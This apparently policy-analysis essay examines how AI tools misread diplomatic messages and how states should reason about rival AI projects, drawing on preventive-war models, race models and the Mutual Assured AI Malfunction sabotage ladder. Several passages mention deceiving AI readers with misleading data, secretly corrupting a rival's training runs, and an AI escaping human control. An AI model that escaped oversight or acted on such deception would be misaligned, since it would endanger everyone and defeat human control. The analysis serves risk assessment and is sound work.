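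The timing of the signals also limits what Payne's games can show about how AI reads a message. Players saw an opponent's signal only after both sides had moved, so they were interpreting a record of past words and actions and never had to decide how to react to a fresh warning. Learning how AI would handle a notice like the one about agents in March requires a different experiment.

The 2026 benchmark has no correct answers and no human comparison, so it cannot show whether the models gave worse advice than diplomats would have. Its multiple-choice format also leaves out options a diplomat would normally consider. When the researchers let models reject the listed answers on a sample of arms control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 responses, each time proposing conditional cooperation. Scoring the original answers as "cooperate" or "do not cooperate" had hidden those conditions,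 as a careless summary would.

A comparison with real crises would help. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares its models' moves with records of how states behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Even if the two matched closely, the comparison would leave out the officials, lawyers and allies who might question a machine's advice. Governments can learn more about their own risk by testing the exact system they use, with its instructions and documents, since it may behave differently from the public model it is built on.

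### How people respond to machines

Whether a bad interpretation does harm depends partly on the people who receive it. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) noted in *Algorithms and Influence* that relatively little research had explored how AI affects military decisions. The two opposite dangers are automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject its advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

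Trusting an AI system too little or too much can be deadly. In 1988 the combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected this and shot the aircraft down. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more errors of automation bias with a system that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a translation tool has worked perfectly for months, its mistakes may therefore go unnoticed.

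Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. This is encouraging, but the researchers could not prove that military training was the reason. Identifying a target also has a correct answer, whereas experienced diplomats may disagree for years about what a rival meant.

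People also interpret a rival's act differently if a machine was involved. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible, because humans have less control over whether to carry them out. Experts also forgive AI errors less readily, according to a finding cited by Just Security, so a government whose AI caused an accident would have a reason to blame a human operator instead. If the rival discovered the lie, it would have good grounds to doubt the rest of the explanation.

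### What to do about it

Very little of the practical advice that follows from this has been through a direct test:

| Advice | Nearest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Senders: use plain wording | Changes in wording can alter models' advice | Inference: nobody in these studies tested which diplomatic wording is safest |
| Senders: state dates and scope, use several channels and confirm in person | None in these studies | Inference |
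| Receivers: keep the original text | Some models gave different advice in different languages | Inference |
| Receivers: run several models, several times | Models and repeated runs often disagree | Partly tested: the disagreement is real, but these studies did not test whether combining answers improves them |
| Receivers: ask for the strongest innocent explanation | A similar instruction made one small model less aggressive | Partly tested: the effect was on aggression, not accuracy |

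### Writing for a machine reader

A sender should assume that a tool will cut the message to one sentence. The notice about the March test would be safer worded this way: "This is notice of a test, not a threat. From 3 to 5 March, AI agents will run on a company's own network and might reach your systems by mistake. If they do, we will call you within two hours." This version mentions the possible mistake in the same sentence as the test, so a summary is less likely to separate them.

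The sender can also write its own one-sentence summary and attach a human translation. It should use the same term for each thing throughout, because a tool might treat "super intelligence" and "AI" as separate subjects. If the sender wants to leave something open, it should say so: "We have not decided how we would respond, and this message does not announce a response." This wording is less elegant, but a translation of it is less likely to imply a decision the sender hasn't made.

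Before sending the message, staff can have several models translate and summarise it, then check whether the dates, the uncertainty and the promise to call are still there. They should do this on secure machines. If any of these details is missing, the sentence that contained it is worth rewriting. The rival's system may still produce a different summary, even if the check finds no problems.

The same text should go through more than one channel, perhaps an embassy as well as the incident channel, so that the receiver can compare versions. Each copy needs the same reference number. Otherwise an AI tool might count three copies as three warnings, or treat small differences between translations as a change in position.

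For anything serious, an official should then call a counterpart and ask what they understood the message to mean. Just Security argues that if fewer people are involved in military decisions, more are probably needed in diplomacy. It points out that in the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy mainly needed to know how far the Soviet Union was willing to go. In a conversation, each side can ask the other about this and correct a misunderstanding before an AI system bases more advice on it.

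### Checking a machine's reading

The receiver should keep the original message next to every translation and summary, and require the tool to show which original sentence supports each claim. In the example, an official would then see that "promises" came from "do not expect". Someone who reads the original language should check any sentence that could justify retaliation.

Keeping the original also helps against deception, because a rival that knows a machine will read its messages can write them to fool it. *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* (Wilner, Babb and Davis, 2021) reports that smugglers in the Mediterranean have already done something similar, sending out misleading mobile phone data to confuse the AI that European authorities used to track them.

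Running several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models misreads a message 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. But if half of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same bad translation, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time. Each model should therefore start from the original text, and when the models disagree, the message should go to a human expert rather than be decided by majority vote.

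Staff should also report every run, because an official who wants a hostile reading can usually get one by asking again. If a model calls a harmless message hostile in 20% of runs, five runs have a 67% chance of producing at least one hostile reading, but only a 6% chance of producing a hostile majority. Making the model's answers less random makes them more consistent, but the model may then repeat the same mistake every time.

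Elbaum and Panter came closest to testing the effect of asking for an innocent explanation. They repeated a version of Rivera and colleagues' wargame with a small model from the French developer Mistral. When they told the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Telling it to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions lowered the score by 28%. They ran each version only ten times and did not measure whether the simulated nations achieved their other aims.

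A less aggressive answer may also be wrong. If the rival is attacking, an instruction to look for peaceful explanations could delay the defence. The receiver should ask for the strongest innocent explanation, the strongest hostile one, and the evidence that would tell them apart. In the March example, the innocent explanation is that an agent strayed from the announced test, and the hostile one is that the sender announced a test to cover an attack. The receiver can isolate the affected server at once, check whether the agent came from the company's network, and see whether the phone rings within two hours.

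## Choosing a response while doubt remains

Even if the call comes on time, the caller's explanation may leave the official unsure. A receiver that has checked a claim as well as it can usually ends up with a probability and has to decide which responses that probability justifies. After a Chinese company's announcement, for example, the official in Washington put the chance that the company had a tool as good as Mythos at 27%, which is high enough to justify some responses but not others.

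### How sure is sure enough

Suppose that the tool, if it is as good as claimed, will do 50 units of damage through software flaws that the government could fix now for 5 units. If the probability that the claim is true is 27%, the expected damage is 13.5 units, so the government should fix the flaws. It should do so at any probability above 5 ÷ 50, or 10%.

Now suppose the 27% probability applies to a far more dangerous system, and some officials want to destroy the data centres where the rival runs it. The attack would cause a loss of 500 units and avert a loss of 1,000 if the danger is real. At 27%, the expected loss averted is 270, which is less than the loss the attack would cause. The attack makes sense only if the probability that the danger is real exceeds 500 ÷ 1,000, or 50%.

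The exact probability matters only near a threshold. If two of the official's colleagues put the chance at 15% and 45%, all three should still agree to fix the flaws and not to attack. This is fortunate because the most important judgements in international politics also tend to be the most subjective, as Friedman observes in *War and Chance*. One failure he lists is the 2003 overestimate of the chance that Saddam Hussein was pursuing weapons of mass destruction.

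This calculation leaves out many factors, and many of them raise the threshold for an attack. If the attack has only a 60% chance of working, it averts 600 units of damage on average, and the threshold rises to 83%. If the rival would also retaliate and do 300 units of damage, the total loss of 800 exceeds the 600 averted, even if the government were certain that the rival was dangerous. A rival that was never dangerous may retaliate just as hard, and the attack would give it a reason to become dangerous.

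If the rival notices preparations for an attack, it may strike first or move its work to harder-to-find sites, which would leave the government less sure than before.

*The rival AI deployment problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a government that is over 75% sure a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. Although a simple calculation would favor attacking, the essay suggests that an agreement before deployment may be the least bad option, because sanctions, covert operations and military strikes could all escalate. It doesn't resolve whether either side could convince the other that it was keeping the agreement.

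### Why waiting can seem worse

A government may have reason to attack early if its rival is growing stronger, because waiting for better evidence may mean having to fight later on worse terms. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that such a shift in power can cause a war even between states that know everything about each other.

Suppose two states share 100 units a year. A war would permanently destroy 20 of them and give the other 80 to the winner. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 a year from war. Then one state comes close to an AI breakthrough that will raise its chance to 80%. After the breakthrough, it could expect 64 a year from war and would accept no less in a settlement, leaving the other state at most 36. The other state can expect 40 a year by fighting now, so it attacks if it cares enough about later years.

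If the rising state could guarantee the other 45 a year permanently, both would do better than by fighting today. But the shift in power that weakens promises of restraint would also make this guarantee worthless after the breakthrough, as *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* from Political Violence at a Glance explains.

In Powell's model, the declining state goes to war if the rising state's expected share from war will grow by more than peace saves. Here that share grows by 24 units, and peace saves only 20. If the breakthrough raised the rising state's chance of winning only to 70%, its share would grow by 16 and the declining state would wait.

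This limits what a sender can achieve by proving that its AI is weak. Such proof does little good if the rival fears what the AI will do in two years, and evidence that a breakthrough is near might lead the rival to attack sooner. Powell also points out that learning more can make war more likely between states whose aims really conflict. In the 1930s, Britain made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it became more certain.

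Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, give more reason to favour openness. They note that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make. If rivals can see the investment clearly, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace holds. If a state can hide the investment, it may hope to present its new strength as a fait accompli, and a rival that suspects this may strike without conclusive evidence. According to Duck of Minerva, the key innovation in their model is a delay between the investment and its effect on the chance of victory, which gives the other state time to attack. In AI, rivals may have months of warning while a data centre is being built, but perhaps none once it is running.

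The political scientist Jack Levy argues that a preventive attack is most likely when a limited shift in power crosses an important military threshold. His clearest example is the nuclear threshold, and his cases include Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. AI has no equally clear threshold, so a government may think a rival is about to cross one that the rival does not know exists.

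### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using the fear of sabotage as a deterrent. They argue that no great power would let another gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because a state with such a system could dominate the others or, if it lost control of the system, endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore disable a threatening project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

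Their example of an escalation ladder runs from mild to severe:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and study their facilities.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training, so that the model turns out worse than expected.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike the same targets.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centres, or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

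Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by building it underground, because that would take three to five times as long and hackers and insiders could still reach it.

In their account, a state can expect to lose its project if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The AI's actual capabilities matter only insofar as they affect those beliefs. Suppose four rivals watch a harmless project, and each has a 10% chance in a given year of wrongly judging it dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one will have a reason to attack it that year.

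Rivals may also recognise a dangerous project too late. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI systems that do AI research without human help, and estimate that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. If an intelligence agency took three months to confirm such a speed-up, the project would by then have made progress that used to take two and a half years. METR had inside access at Anthropic and found that even a doubling of speed is hard to recognise. A foreign agency working from stolen messages is unlikely to do better.

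Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they need not rely on spies alone. AI inspectors might one day report only whether a site was creating dangerous models. Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to agree on the escalation ladder in advance. But their ladder ranks attacks, not AI capabilities, so a developer cannot learn from it what would provoke the first attack. They call defining thresholds for attack and watching rival projects "wicked problems", which need constant adjustment and have no purely technical solution.

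Covert sabotage may go unrecognized because, they note, training runs are so unpredictable that many cyberattacks could pass for ordinary faults. Mistaking an attack for a software bug avoids a crisis, but the victim then learns nothing about its rival's readiness to attack, and deterrence depends on that knowledge. A developer whose training run fails by accident may also suspect sabotage.

Critics question whether the danger justifies the threat. Patell and Guest cite researchers who doubt that AI could give one state a decisive advantage, since that state would also have to limit the harm from retaliation to a bearable level. *Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers this doubt by suggesting that AI might find an enemy's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, or destroy the enemy's infrastructure while leaving its nuclear weapons untouched. An AI that escaped human control would also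 endanger everybody, even if it gave its owner no advantage.

Sabotage may also only delay a determined rival. *The rival AI deployment problem* cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges without ending its nuclear programme, and warns that failed operations may lead to harsher ones. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to give states a reason to accept verification and do not want it to last for decades, so a delay may be all they need. This is a fair answer on delay but not on escalation, because a government whose sabotage fails while talks are stalled will still face pressure to try something stronger.

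Patell and Guest also object that the proposal leaves little room for trust. They quote Hendrycks and Khoja's 2025 claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them", and reply that it overlooks the trust a state might build through restraint. A supporter of deterrence could answer that restraint does not protect against an AI that its owner cannot control. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, because they think a state's own conduct affects whether its rivals race.

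The threat of sabotage is most convincing against a huge, conspicuous project whose owner has announced its purpose. It is much less useful against a project hidden in data centres that also serve ordinary customers, because a government might have to either attack when it is 27% sure the project exists or wait until it is too late.

### Does knowing more make rivals safer?

Better information would prevent some of these mistakes, but it might also make both sides more reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster, which is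 worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if another team does, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Highest possible capability (μ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
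|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that does not know its own capability cannot tell whether it needs to cut corners. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, but a weak team wins only when the other is also weak. If each team knows both capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever the other is close behind, even if both are strong. The third row is an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that more information increases the danger. When enmity is lower and skill matters less than risk-taking, two teams that know each other's capability are safer than two that know only their own.

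Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the race, so a higher score makes winning more likely but doesn't guarantee it, as it did in the earlier model. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 wins 60% of the time when decisiveness is 2 and 88% when it is 10. In their main simulation, which assumes high enmity, states that knew each other's capability were safer than states that knew only their own when decisiveness was below about 6, and in more danger when it was above that. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners does little to help a state win, even in a close race.

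They find both effects in history. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried to catch up. South Africa assembled a nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 without setting off a race. They argue that honest Soviet figures might have prevented the arms build-up over the missile gap. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because nobody can measure decisiveness directly and the authors knew how each race had turned out.

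Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast how long the work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a technology's development and secrecy near the end. A government should therefore be more careful about revealing how close the AI race is if it expects a lead of a few months to settle the race than if it expects the laggard to catch up by copying.

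The size of the gap between leader and laggard also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, an only moderately hostile laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader, so news that it is far behind might calm it. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of this research, a larger gap increased the risk when enmity was high.

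The two models that compare levels of information leave out attacks on a rival, spying and choices about what to disclose. Teams in them either know a capability exactly or know only the range it was drawn from, whereas a real government may have an estimate, such as 27%, that it only partly trusts. Debs and Monteiro include attacks but not careless development. A government that mainly fears a preventive attack therefore has a reason to be open about what it is building. A government more worried that both sides will neglect safety should be cautious about publishing evidence that they are evenly matched.

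### Cheaper ways to act on a doubt

A government that is 27% sure has several options short of an attack:

| Response | Benefit if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | How the rival may take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden defences | Less damage from an attack | The price of the repairs | Calmly, unless the government is protecting its AI data centres |
| Buy more information | A better decision later | Money and time | As preparation for sabotage, if it discovers spies |
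| Ask for a specific proof | Evidence, or a refusal that is mildly suspicious | Some goodwill, and perhaps a concession | As an attempt to steal secrets |
| Match a disclosure | The rival has a reason to reveal more | A secret | As a fair exchange, or as a boast |

Hardening is the easiest response to justify because it also helps against other attackers. If the repairs in the first example prevented 5 units of damage by ordinary criminals, they would be worth making even if the rival were harmless. But Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify AI data centres, because even a rumour of it could make rivals fear a bid for dominance. They compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences.

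More information is valuable only if it might change the decision. The independent test in the earlier example would move the estimate from 27% to 75% after a pass or 8% after a failure. The government could skip the 5-unit repairs after a failure, but this would save less than 1 unit on average. If the government is considering the 500-unit attack, the same test is worth about 70 units, because there is a 29% chance of a pass, which would justify an attack the government would otherwise reject.

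This gives a dangerous rival a strong motive to refuse the test or fail it on purpose. If half of the dangerous rivals that could pass chose to fail, a failure would lower the estimate only to 20%. The government should then make the repairs whatever the result, so the test would not help it decide whether to make them. It may get a more accurate result if it first makes a believable promise not to attack a rival that passes.

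A refusal does not prove that a rival is dangerous either, since harmless rivals also have secrets to protect. If half of harmless rivals and 80% of dangerous ones would refuse, a refusal raises the estimated probability that a rival is dangerous from 27% to 37%, still well below the 50% that even the simplest case for an attack requires. A refusal is more informative when the request is narrower, such as for one test result or the records of one data centre, because a harmless rival has less reason to object.

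Matching a rival's disclosures works best in small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other stops. *The IAEA Solution* models a larger exchange, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A government that worries about revealing that the race is close can choose disclosures that don't show who is ahead. For example, each side could describe how it keeps AI agents off the internet during hacking tests.
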